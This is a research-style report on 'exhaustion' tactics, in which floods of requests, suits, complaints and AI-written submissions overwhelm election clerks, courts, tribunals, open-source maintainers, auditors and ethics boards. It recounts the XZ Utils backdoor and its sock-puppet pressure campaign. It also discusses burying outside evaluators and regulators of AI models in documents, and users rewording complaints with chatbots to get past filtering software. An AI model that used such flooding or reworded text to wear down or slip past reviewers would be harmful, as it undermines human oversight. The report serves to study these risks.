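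Green argues that motives varied within the campaign. She distinguishes the national figures who promoted it from the activists who file several requests a week and the occasional senders who paste in a template when asked. She thinks most of the activists and occasional senders sincerely believe they are protecting elections. For them the overload was incidental, since they would have lost nothing if the clerks could have answered everything instantly. No organiser is on record as wanting to tie up the offices. Judging by the evidence, the organisers most likely wanted the records and did not much care how much work the requests made for the clerks.

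The case for bad faith is stronger where requesters pursued one person. Celia Nabor, an election official in Maricopa County, resigned partly because of the strain of handling the requests. People then demanded all of her texts and emails and asked whether she and her staff had been disciplined. Others published her home address online and threatened her. The later requests look like punishment or a search for material to use against her, since she had already left and delay could not have been their purpose. Her treatment also gave colleagues who saw it a new reason to leave.

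### Mass challenges to voters

American activists have also filed challenges in bulk, asking officials to check whether particular people are entitled to vote. Georgia's 2021 election law lets one voter challenge any number of others. By the summer of 2023, activists had challenged nearly 100,000 registrations, and ProPublica found that six people had filed about 89,000 of the challenges. Software such as EagleAI makes this practical by comparing voter rolls with other public data and listing registrations that look out of date.

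The six challengers could not have investigated 89,000 people individually, but each challenge still requires an official to decide about a real voter. A more obvious aim than exhausting the officials is to remove names from the roll or make people prove that they may vote. The challengers would want that result even if officials could decide every case in a second. The challenges do burden the office, but the usual explanation, that the challengers expected to find ineligible voters, is enough to account for that burden.

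Voter challenges are also among the few organised hostile campaigns that Schmitz and colleagues found in their collection of surges. They included a surge only if an official or a reputable outside source had linked it to AI. They warn that such a link cannot establish how much AI contributed, and it is even weaker evidence of what the organisers wanted.

### Whether the workload made officials leave

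A 2024 survey measured workload separately from threats. Kimball reports in *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials* that 62% of local election officials thought burdensome requests significantly impeded their work. About 72% agreed that a few requests took up a disproportionate share of their time, and 64% said requests took longer to process than four years earlier. About 13% said they received no unduly burdensome requests.

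The officials decided for themselves what counted as unduly burdensome, and an official who dislikes a requester may well find his request more burdensome than one of the same length from someone friendly. Still, their answers fit the other evidence that a few heavy requests cause most of the strain. Only 37% favoured hiring more records staff, which is surprising if the main problem was a shortage of hours, while 83% wanted to charge requesters for the extra time.

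About two in five of the local officials who ran the 2020 election had left before the 2024 election cycle, according to Bipartisan Policy Center research that Connecticut Public (2025) reported. Rachel Orey, who leads the centre's work on elections, said this was in line with the burnout, threats and harassment that officials faced. But turnover had been rising long before 2020, and some of those who left would have retired or changed jobs anyway.

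Threats are the main rival explanation. The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026) went to 8,760 officials in January and February 2026, and 834, fewer than one in ten, answered. Of those, 32% said that someone had threatened, harassed or abused them, down from 38% a year earlier, and more than half feared that such treatment would make it harder to keep or recruit staff. People with a bad experience to report may have been more likely to answer, so the true figure could be below 32%.

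Both surveys questioned people still in the job, so neither can show why others left. Green's claim that floods of requests contribute to the exodus is plausible, and Nabor's case supports it. But nobody has separated the officials who left because of the paperwork from those who left because strangers threatened them.

The order of events in Washoe County suggests that staff departures can also make a records campaign harder to handle. Most of the nine people in the county's elections office in August 2022 had joined in 2021 or 2022, after a string of departures, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Pro-Trump activists swamp election officials with sprawling records requests*. The office had therefore lost much of its experience before Lindell's campaign began, and a beginner presumably needs longer to work out which records the law allows her to release.

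### Scientology and the tax agency

People often cite the Church of Scientology's dispute with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as proof that litigation can exhaust a government body. The IRS withdrew the tax exemption of Scientology's main church in 1967, arguing that it was a business run for the benefit of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard. Courts upheld that view several times over the next 25 years. But in October 1993 the IRS exempted about 150 Scientology organisations.

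The evidence of intent is much better here than in the election cases. Hubbard had written that "the purpose of the suit is to harass and discourage rather than win". In 1997 Douglas Frantz of the New York Times quoted an article from a magazine for Scientologists, which boasted that the church's attack was "impinging on their resources in a major way" and had become "a costly war of attrition".

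The church's leader, David Miscavige, described the effect to 10,000 followers on the night he announced the exemption. A critic of the church later published an annotated transcript, *David Miscavige's IAS speech, 8 October 1993*. Miscavige said that Scientologists had filed thousands of requests for government documents and had sued whenever the IRS refused. He said the government's lawyers had spent their whole budget on these cases and could not afford to attend a conference where they were due to speak. He had good reason to exaggerate, since he was celebrating a victory.

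Accounts of the number of lawsuits vary widely. Frantz reports that the church and its members at one time had more than 50 suits pending against the IRS and its officials. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Scientology Agreement With IRS Comes to Light* (1998) says that the church agreed to drop thousands. Miscavige's speech suggests how both could be true. He spoke of more than 2,500 pending court cases over individual members' tax deductions for donations, worth $29 million in all, or under $12,000 each on average. These cases arose because the IRS had refused the deductions, and the members had their own money at stake, though the critic took the cases as a bombardment by the church. The smaller group of suits against the agency and its officials is better evidence of a deliberate campaign.

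It is harder to say whether the suits won the exemption. In October 1991 Miscavige walked into IRS headquarters without an appointment, met the commissioner, Fred Goldberg, and offered to end the litigation in return for the exemptions. Goldberg set up a special committee that bypassed the division that normally handled such matters. The committee kept negotiating even after a court ruled for the IRS in June 1992 in a case about a Scientology organisation. After the committee decided in the church's favour, its chairman told the analysts reviewing the new applications not to consider the substantive issues.

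The IRS and the church both denied that the church's tactics had affected the decision. A senior official told Frantz that Scientology had taken up "a lot of resources" but that the agency had decided on legal grounds. Other officials acknowledged that a refusal would have prolonged an expensive fight and left individual officials exposed to personal lawsuits.

Exhaustion was only one of several possible causes of the settlement. The church's lawyers hired private investigators to look into the private lives of IRS officials, and the church financed a group of whistle-blowers whose disclosures helped bring about congressional hearings in 1989. The IRS also had reason to worry about its own misconduct, since a judge had criticised it in 1990 for using abusive methods to obtain church records. The agency also said that its objections had weakened because Hubbard had died in 1986 and the church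 had removed members who had committed crimes against the government. The church paid $12.5 million as part of the settlement.

The suits probably help explain why the IRS agreed to negotiate, because they gave Miscavige something valuable to offer. They explain less well why the IRS then conceded almost everything, even though it had usually won in court.

From 1992, Scientologists also filed 40 to 50 suits against a much smaller opponent, the Cult Awareness Network, and its officers. The network was a non-profit group that opposed organisations it regarded as cults. Its lawyer called the suits a campaign to destroy it, while a lawyer for many of the Scientologists said that they were fighting discrimination, because the network had barred them from its conferences. The network went bankrupt in 1996, but the immediate cause was a $1.8 million judgment in a different case, brought by a man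 whom a "deprogrammer" had forcibly detained. The Scientologists' lawyer also represented him. The cost of defending the dozens of other suits may have left the network less able to survive the judgment.

### XZ Utils and the helpful stranger

An attacker can gain more from a tired reviewer than delay or a resignation. XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems use, and Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and largely alone. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. The following spring, two other strangers, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress.

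Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists their messages by date. Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June 2022 Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by the end of the year Tan could change the code directly.

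In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in a new release. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it a month later while investigating why logins were using so much processing power. The malicious version had reached only test releases of the main Linux systems.

The backdoor leaves little doubt that Tan acted in bad faith, but the evidence that Kumar and Ens were working with him is circumstantial. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, and neither wrote to the list again. In March 2024, similar accounts urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the compromised release. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, searched the project's records and found no direct links between the accounts. Most people who have studied the case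 think Kumar and Ens were fake identities. That seems right, because their complaints served Tan's purpose so well.

It is less clear that Kumar and Ens changed Collin's mind. He had already accepted four of Tan's patches when Kumar first complained. On 19 May 2022 he wrote that his resources were too limited and that Tan might have a bigger role in future. Five of the seven messages from Kumar and Ens that Cox lists came after that date. The pressure may have hurried Collin, but Tan's reliable help and Collin's existing exhaustion would probably have led to the same result more slowly.

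Collin could have read all seven emails from those two months in a few minutes, so the models of reading time don't explain any effect the emails had. If they worked, it was by making a conscientious man feel that he was letting people down at a time when someone was offering to help.

The outcome was capture rather than exit. A reviewer who accepts an attacker's help gives the attacker part of the body's review capacity, instead of just reducing it, as a resignation would. Tan reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and prepared releases. Only eight of his changes were malicious, but Collin later had to check almost three years of Tan's work to be sure of that. The discovery also brought Collin so much email, much of it kind, that he wrote on his Tukaani website that he had no time to answer most of it.

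F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, may have faced an earlier attempt of this kind. F-Droid's Hans-Christoph Steiner recalled that a newcomer had offered an improvement to its search function while unfamiliar accounts pressed the maintainers to accept it. According to Willison, the code turned out to contain a flaw that could have exposed the database to attack.

Tan spent more than two years on the XZ operation, which limits how many people could copy it. Przymus and Durieux found that most of his contributions were documentation and translations, some of which he probably produced with automated tools. They warn that language models could now generate believable contributions with much less effort. An attacker could therefore offer help to dozens of tired maintainers at once and wait to see who accepted.

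### Habitual litigants

Courts have long dealt with people who sue again and again. By 1989 Jessie McDonald had sent the US Supreme Court 73 filings in 18 years. In *In re McDonald* the court barred him from filing one kind of petition unless he paid the usual fee. It reasoned that every paper, however repetitive or frivolous, takes up some of its limited resources. But McDonald averaged about four filings a year at a court that receives thousands, so he can only have taken up a tiny share of its time.

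A few senders can account for much of an office's work. The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Education, which investigates discrimination in schools, received 18,804 complaints in the 2022 fiscal year. One person filed 7,339 of them, or 39%. Catherine Lhamon, who led the office, said that this person's complaints were sometimes justified, so the office would have missed real discrimination if it had ignored them all. These figures count complaints, not hours, and an investigator can probably deal with the thousandth complaint about the same issue faster than the first.

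There is no sign that McDonald or this complainant wanted to exhaust anyone. Most habitual litigants seem to want to win, and some cannot accept that they have lost. Their cases show how much work one determined person can create within the rules. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the effort of preparing each claim has so far kept such people rare enough for courts to handle them one at a time. An AI agent removes that limit, and a litigant who uses one may not notice how much work he is causing.

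### What the targets had in common

An organisation's size seems to matter less than the number of people an attacker has to wear down. The IRS was a very large agency, but Scientology's suits fell on the lawyers defending it and on officials the church had sued by name. A clerk with two employees has little help, and Collin had even less.

All of them also felt they had to answer. The clerks were legally required to, and eight states allow three days or less to respond to a records request. Collin owed nobody a reply, but he apologised to a stranger for being slow. A volunteer on an ethics board may be in much the same position, since the conscientiousness that makes her a good reviewer also makes it hard for her to ignore a complaint.

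The most personal attacks needed the fewest messages. The Southern California air board received more than 20,000 emails and still decided on time, while Collin faced seven. An attacker who knows a reviewer's name can write to her directly, question her competence, ask for her correspondence or sue her, and each of these burdens her far more than the reading does. Anonymous review would remove some of this exposure, but a clerk or a judge cannot work anonymously.

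None of these cases includes documented use of AI to write large numbers of messages to wear down a small office or a named reviewer. The election requests of 2022 mostly came from templates, so once a county had decided what it could release, it could send everyone the same answer. If senders had used a language model to vary what they asked for, the clerk would have had to work out a separate answer to each request.

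## Surges since 2022 that nobody organised

Most of the surges that public bodies and volunteer projects have faced since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were incidental, but they indicate what an attacker could achieve. If a surge slowed an office down or made it close a channel, an attacker who sent the same volume could expect much the same result. If the office coped, an attacker would have to send more, or send something harder to read. Attackers could probably do more damage than these surges did, because they can choose the weakest office and the worst week.

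### Eighty-four surges

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan published the widest collection of such surges in August 2026. They use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI tools and strains a government service. They covered 13 areas of government, including benefits, courts and public consultations, in 12 countries. Using a language model with web search, they listed 2,288 services that might be affected and gathered evidence on nearly all of them. One of the researchers then decided which to keep.

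A case had to pass three tests. There had to be a plausible, specific way that AI made requests to that service easier to make. Official statements or another good source had to show a matching change in demand, and rising figures alone did not count. The government body or a reputable outside source also had to have blamed AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed, about one in 27. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them.

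Requests became more numerous in 60% of the cases and longer or more complex in 90%, and half the cases showed both. In 87%, people had AI write the text and then submitted it themselves, so software that fills in forms on government websites on its own has played little part so far. German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. Some of these courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The 90% figure may be too high for surges in general, because officials recognise AI by its prose and would not notice it behind a short web form.

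Besides the few organised hostile campaigns, some cases involved individuals cheating for money. In Brazil, for example, people claimed disability benefit using fake medical certificates generated with AI.

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far. They found overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but less disruption than earlier mass comment campaigns had caused. Governments had responded in just over half the cases, usually with small measures. The harder-hit services included the German social courts, the Dutch offices that hear objections to property valuations, and civil claims systems in Britain and South Korea. In all of these, a successful claim is worth a lot or forces the state to act, and the difficulty of making a claim used to limit how many people filed.

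The method cannot measure AI's contribution or show how common such surges are. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures were rising before ChatGPT existed. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. That could have happened, since officials read the same news and AI is a more comfortable explanation for a backlog than understaffing. The tests also exclude any surge that nobody has publicly blamed on AI, and the true number could be higher or lower.

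### Americans suing without a lawyer

American federal courts can be studied more closely because they publish records of every case and many of the documents. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They also ran an AI-text detector called Pangram on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, with 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026.

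| Period | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints flagged as containing AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 23,210 a year | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The case counts follow the courts' financial year, which ends in September, while the complaint sample follows the calendar year. Because the sample has only 200 complaints a year, the true share for early 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The sample also includes complaints written by lawyers and has too few from people without a lawyer, so the share of self-represented people who use AI is probably higher than 18%.

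Every motion, response and order adds an entry to a court's docket. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The rise came partly from extra cases and partly from a 38% increase in entries per case. Entries per case also rose 23% in cases with lawyers, so lawyers are probably using the same tools.

Even so, self-represented cases took no longer to finish. The share that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range, so an attempt to cause delay by filing this much would have failed. But the figures don't measure whether judges and their clerks gave each filing less attention, as the experience of American patent examiners suggests they would.

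One persistent litigant can still take up a lot of a court's time. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* retells a New York Times account of Donald Sauve, a Minnesota man who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge. A court threw out his handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later he returned with a typed one, produced with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 further filings. Staff had to read and catalogue them all before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling and ordered the court to shred anything more Sauve sent. Schiltz told the Times that such filings are "an existential threat to the federal courts", though the national figures do not support that so far.

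### Whether the new cases are weaker

Success rates have barely moved, though they should have fallen if AI brings in people with hopeless claims. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Slower cases might look different.

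The results are less favourable for complaints that read like AI. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, scored complaints on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The sample covered civil rights cases and a mix of cases under other federal statutes, all brought by self-represented plaintiffs who wrote their complaints freely instead of filling in a court form. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered, although they cited more law. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but the lower figure rests on three wins out of 47, too few to support a conclusion.

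These results are more compatible than they seem, because flagged complaints made up about a sixth of those that Cohen-Sasson compared. A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by little more than one point. The gap also doesn't show that AI spoils good cases, since AI may lead people to file more weak ones. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Cohen-Sasson said that the effort of drafting used to discourage people from filing weak claims, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users where a lawyer might have warned them.

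### Rival explanations for the court surge

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI caused the rise in filings by people without lawyers. It points out that these filings began to climb in 2021, well before ChatGPT, and that American households have since run up record debts. People who fall behind on their debts get sued, and they cannot pay for a lawyer.

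But people who get sued are defendants, and almost all the growth is among plaintiffs. According to Shah and Levy, cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from 19,705 per year before AI to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 also gives the debt explanation little support. Georgetown Law states that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, but *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), which leaves out a few unusual districts, reports that it never rose above 12.1% between 2005 and 2022.

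Georgetown Law also distrusts the AI detector, partly because nobody had tested it on legal writing. But Shah and Levy's sample was in effect such a test, and the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from the years up to 2022. It may still miss AI text that someone has reworded, in which case the true share is higher than 18%.

Zhang and colleagues, who all work for an AI company, tried to isolate the effect by using prisoners as a comparison group. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, but a change in a court's fees, record-keeping or backlog would affect their petitions too. By 2025 the self-represented share among everyone else had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners, or 5.7 points after the researchers removed a slight earlier trend. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page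 form, as one would expect if AI increases filings mainly by making drafting easier.

Politics is the best of the rival explanations, and the comparison with prisoners cannot rule it out. Only 1.5 of the 6.6 points had appeared by September 2024. The rest came in the following year, when a new administration froze new civil rights lawsuits at the Justice Department and dropped or rolled back dozens of consumer protection cases. Civil rights is one of the areas where self-representation grew most. These changes would hardly affect prisoners' petitions, but someone who had relied on the government to sue an employer or a bank might decide to bring the case himself.

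AI probably explains a good part of the rise, since case counts started climbing before the change of government and the amount of flagged text climbed with them. Nobody knows how much of the 2025 jump is due to AI. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown whether AI produces lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed. He is right, because finding AI text in a complaint doesn't show whether the plaintiff would have sued without AI.

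### What the new plaintiffs gain

Four universities rejected the son of Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, who believes they did so because of his son's race. Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing, but none took the cases. He and his son wrote the complaints with AI, which Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, called "a game changer". They have partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits dismissed.

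The settlement figures suggest that he is not an isolated case. About 390 self-represented cases a quarter settled within 180 days before AI, and more than 900 did by 2025. A settlement normally gives the plaintiff something, so perhaps 500 more people a quarter now get something, even though their chances in any one case have hardly changed. Judicial dismissals rose over the same period from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500. Cohen-Sasson adds that a hearing has some value even to people who lose. He also reports that 79% of the flagged complaints came from people with no earlier case in his sample, compared with 70% of the others.

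It is less clear that the new plaintiffs could not afford to sue before. Courts waive the filing fee for those who declare they cannot pay it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36%. Many of the new plaintiffs may resemble Zhong, who has a good job but could not find a lawyer willing to take the case.

A court has to process a justified claim as carefully as a bad one, and usually for longer, so claims from people without lawyers add to its work even when they have merit. Georgetown Law objects to describing these people as a burden and would rather blame the companies that file debt claims in bulk, which is fair as a judgment about who deserves blame.

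### Tribunals and complaint offices

British employment tribunals have coped much less well than the American courts. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) reports that claims rose 39% in the year to March 2026 and that tribunals are now listing some hearings for 2029. Freedman thinks AI is clearly important but may not be the only cause. Lay-offs and changes in employment law also affect how many people bring claims, and nobody has studied the tribunals the way Zhang and colleagues studied the federal courts.

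The size of the surge may explain much of the difference. Self-represented plaintiffs are a minority in the federal courts, so total civil filings in 2025 were only about 14% above their average before AI. A rise of 39% is much more likely to use up a body's spare capacity. The delay in the tribunals is the sort an attacker would want. Witnesses forget and claimants give up when a hearing is three years away, so an employer with a weak defence benefits without having to organise the surge.

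TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (November 2026) describes similar trouble at other British bodies. Councils and other authorities said complaints had grown in both number and length while budgets stayed the same. Many staff blamed chatbots, which also cite sources that do not exist or are irrelevant. Staff have to check these sources, so even a complaint with a simple main point takes longer to handle. These are impressions from people under pressure, and they do not separate the work AI has added from the work that short-staffed councils already had.

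The largest surge is at the United States' Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks and lenders. It received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024, according to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*. In 2025 it received 6.6 million, 88% of them about credit reports, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

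AI explains only part of these surges. Complaints about credit reports rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than 5 million in 2025, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) attributes the increase to many factors, some of them overlapping, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. In its annual report, the CFPB (2026) blamed credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit files. Many of the complaints seem to come from templates rather than chatbots, which would more naturally vary the wording. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* compared published complaint texts and found that 59.3% of those from 2025 were identical to another complaint, up from 3.2% in 2015.

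Senders have a reason to switch from templates to AI. Credit reporting agencies use software that rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and the bureau has acknowledged that people use ChatGPT to write complaints that get past the software, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). The 59.3% would not include complaints that a chatbot had reworded, so AI could account for a substantial share of complaints without being counted in that figure.

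Credit repair comes closer to the exhaustion tactic than anything else in this group. Under American law, a credit reporting agency generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute and must delete any entry it cannot verify. If the agency is too busy to check, the default is deletion, which favours the customer even if he owed the money. Most credit repair firms presumably want entries removed and do not care how, but a firm that noticed the effect of volume would have a strong incentive to send more disputes.

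It is hard to tell how much the surge has harmed the bureau itself. The CFPB says that abuse delays legitimate complaints, but it also says in its annual report that it kept handling complaints efficiently. It could do so largely because it forwards most complaints to companies, whose staff had to deal with the 5.9 million it sent them.

### Survey papers and patent applications

In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) liken a surge of survey papers, which summarise a field's earlier work, to a cyberattack on their own field. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2020 and 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey" or "review". The yearly number of papers and their average score on an AI detector both rose faster after 2022. More authors also posted over three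 surveys in a month with few or no collaborators. More than five reviews of a single new technical standard appeared within about a month.

The case is weaker than the title suggests. Computer science grew quickly in those years, so more surveys would have appeared anyway, and several teams may rush to cover the same fashionable subject even without AI. Readers can also ignore a survey, unlike a court faced with a lawsuit. The extra work falls more on the people who run archives and referee papers. ArXiv has since stopped accepting computer science surveys that have not passed peer review, and has capped how much each person may submit.

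Referees may be responding to their workload by handing reviews over to AI. Naito cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. He also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 contained at least two probably invented references that referees had missed. Neither figure proves that workload was the reason, since a referee with only one paper to read may also prefer to let AI review it. But both fit the concern that an overloaded body will keep to its timetable and review less.

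The jump in Japanese patent applications is the most abrupt of these surges. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. People take up a new tool gradually, so a jump of about 50,000 in one month looks more like a few applicants filing in bulk. The surge may not add to Japanese examiners' work for some time, because they take up an application only after someone has requested and paid for its examination, which can happen up to three years after filing. Many of the December applications may never be examined.

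### Open-source software

Maintainers of open-source software, who are often unpaid, review changes that anyone may propose, and they are free to leave. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, used 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit discussions and 13 threads on a mailing list for mentors to work out how AI-written contributions wear maintainers down. They also interviewed 11 maintainers about their responses.

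In their account, the trouble starts when a project receives more proposed changes and bug reports than its maintainers can review. Many look plausible but fail on inspection. One included screenshots of an interface that did not exist. Another reported an imaginary problem, and its sender then submitted a fix that deleted large blocks of working code. Many senders never return. Some want a busier public profile to show employers, and AI lets them get one without understanding the project.

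The maintainers then fall behind, and some find that rejecting a bad change takes longer than writing a good one would have. They also lose a reason for volunteering. Mentors could once tell from a newcomer's mistakes what the newcomer had misunderstood, and helping was rewarding, but one mentor now felt he was doing "free work for robots". A participant on the mailing list reported that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. One project stopped assigning tasks to newcomers, and another blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

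This is the best available evidence that volume can drive reviewers away, but it has clear limits. People who are fed up are more likely to write about it. The researchers also pieced the sequence together from many projects and did not follow any single one from flood to closure. Of the passages they collected, 77 described the flood and only 19 described exhaustion or burnout.

The researchers' figures for 294 popular projects are much less dramatic than the testimony. They used activity in 2023 and 2024 to predict 2025, and found 6.8% more proposed changes than predicted. That is about 520 extra a week, or fewer than two per project. About 497 of the 520 came from people who contributed more than once. At Kibana, a data tool made by the company Elastic, the weekly number rose by 181 between 2024 and 2025. That rise equals about a third of the total excess, and Elastic's own staff presumably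 wrote many of those changes. Bug reports and other issues were 8% below the prediction, although the researchers' checks suggest that their method is unreliable for issues.

Quality did fall among people who contributed only once, with projects accepting their changes 18% less often than expected. Across all contributors, the acceptance rate fell by only about 1%. These numbers do not support Afroz and colleagues' description of the situation as an ecosystem crisis, but they are compatible with severe trouble in some places. The sample consists of large, well-known projects, many with paid staff, and a volunteer who maintains a small library alone has far less spare capacity.

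Projects that pay for reports are especially exposed to surges. Curl, a free program for transferring data, offered rewards for six years to people who found security flaws in it. About one report in six used to be valid. By the end it was one in twenty or thirty, so the maintainers had to read several times as many reports to find each real flaw. Curl ended the rewards in January 2026. According to one account of the decision, seven reports had arrived within 16 hours. The rewards had made it worthwhile to send in reports on the chance that one was valid, because a chatbot can write them for almost nothing. Ending the rewards should discourage this, but it also takes away honest researchers' pay, and it would not discourage someone who wanted to keep the maintainers busy.

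### When the reports are correct

Better AI will not necessarily solve this problem, because maintainers cannot dismiss a report that turns out to be right. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps a public ledger of software flaws its models have found. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though some of the others may have been recent, and maintainers may have repaired some without anyone updating the ledger. Still, finding flaws has clearly become faster than fixing them.

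Correct reports can also repeat one another. The maintainers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, received so many duplicate AI-written reports of security flaws that they redirected such reports away from their private security list. Different people with similar tools are likely to find the same flaws, and a maintainer has to read enough of each report to see whether the flaw is already known.

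An attacker who was already exploiting a serious flaw could report a few hundred minor but real flaws in the same program, hoping to delay the maintainers from reaching the serious one. There is no known case of this, but the maintainers would have no good grounds for refusing the reports and would probably welcome them.

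## Review boards and outside auditors

A stranger can't submit a drug trial to a hospital's ethics board or a set of accounts to an auditing firm the way anyone can send a bug report to an open-source project. These bodies mostly know who is sending them material, and some choose what to examine, so floods of public comments or records requests are a poor guide to how someone might overload them. The overload is more likely to come from the party under review, such as a company that answers an investigator's question with a million pages. The company is entitled to send documents, knows which page matters, and may benefit if nobody reaches it.

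The table applies the six conditions of exposure from the cost models to four kinds of body. The last column separates recorded cases from inference.

| Body | Open intake | Must answer each item | Each item needs a full reading | Few reviewers, hard to replace | What helps the sender | Free, anonymous sending | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics boards | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | A shallow review | No | Accidental overload documented, deliberate flooding inferred |
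| Financial auditors | No | No | No, they sample | Less so | A shallow review | No | Inferred from lawsuits |
| Outside evaluators of AI models | No | No | No, they sample | Yes | A late or shallow review | No | Access documented, no publicly known case of dumping |
| Regulators of AI companies | Only for complaints and tips | Partly | Partly | Yes | A late or shallow review | Only for complaints and tips | Staffing documented, flooding inferred |

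### Burying the reader in documents

The best records of this tactic come from American lawsuits, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In 1977 a committee of the American Bar Association reported that it was "apparently not rare" for parties to mix critical documents with others to obscure their significance. Since 1980, federal court rules have required a party either to hand over documents as it ordinarily keeps them or to sort them to match the other side's requests.

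Lawyers call the practice document dumping, and judges can punish it. In *Stooksbury v. Ross*, a Tennessee property dispute, the defendants produced about 40,000 pages without indicating which requests they answered, and left out basic accounting records. The court eventually entered a default judgment against them, which an appeals court upheld in 2013. In *Branhaven v. BeefTek*, also decided in 2013, a plaintiff sent about 112,000 pages shortly before lawyers were due to question witnesses. The judge made the plaintiff and its lawyers pay part of the other side's costs. She criticised the lawyers for carelessness or worse, but could penalise them without finding that they had meant to hide anything.

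In the largest known case, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the 2008 crash, asked Goldman Sachs for documents in 2010 and received about 2.5 billion pages. At a minute a page, one person reading day and night would need more than 4,700 years. The commission had to report by the end of the year, and its leaders accused the bank of trying to use up the time that remained. Goldman said it was committed to providing what the commission wanted. The commission issued a subpoena, Goldman executives testified a few weeks later, and the final report in January 2011 discussed the bank's dealings in detail.

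A company may also send too many documents for innocent reasons. It risks a penalty if it holds back a relevant one, so its lawyers have good reason to include anything that might qualify, especially when the request is vague. The commission's accusation is therefore weaker evidence of intent than Calderoli's open boast about his amendments in the Italian Senate. But the commission could insist on a usable answer whatever Goldman intended.

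A litigant can overwhelm a reader only with records it already has, and search software has made those easier to handle. A company writing a risk report or an application can create new material, and a language model lets it add another 500 pages of plausible technical appendices with almost no effort. These pages are also harder to search than old emails if the reader doesn't know what is wrong with them.

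### Research ethics boards

An ethics board decides whether a study on people may go ahead. American rules require at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. A full meeting can't vote on a study unless a non-scientist is present, so losing one volunteer can stop a small board's work.

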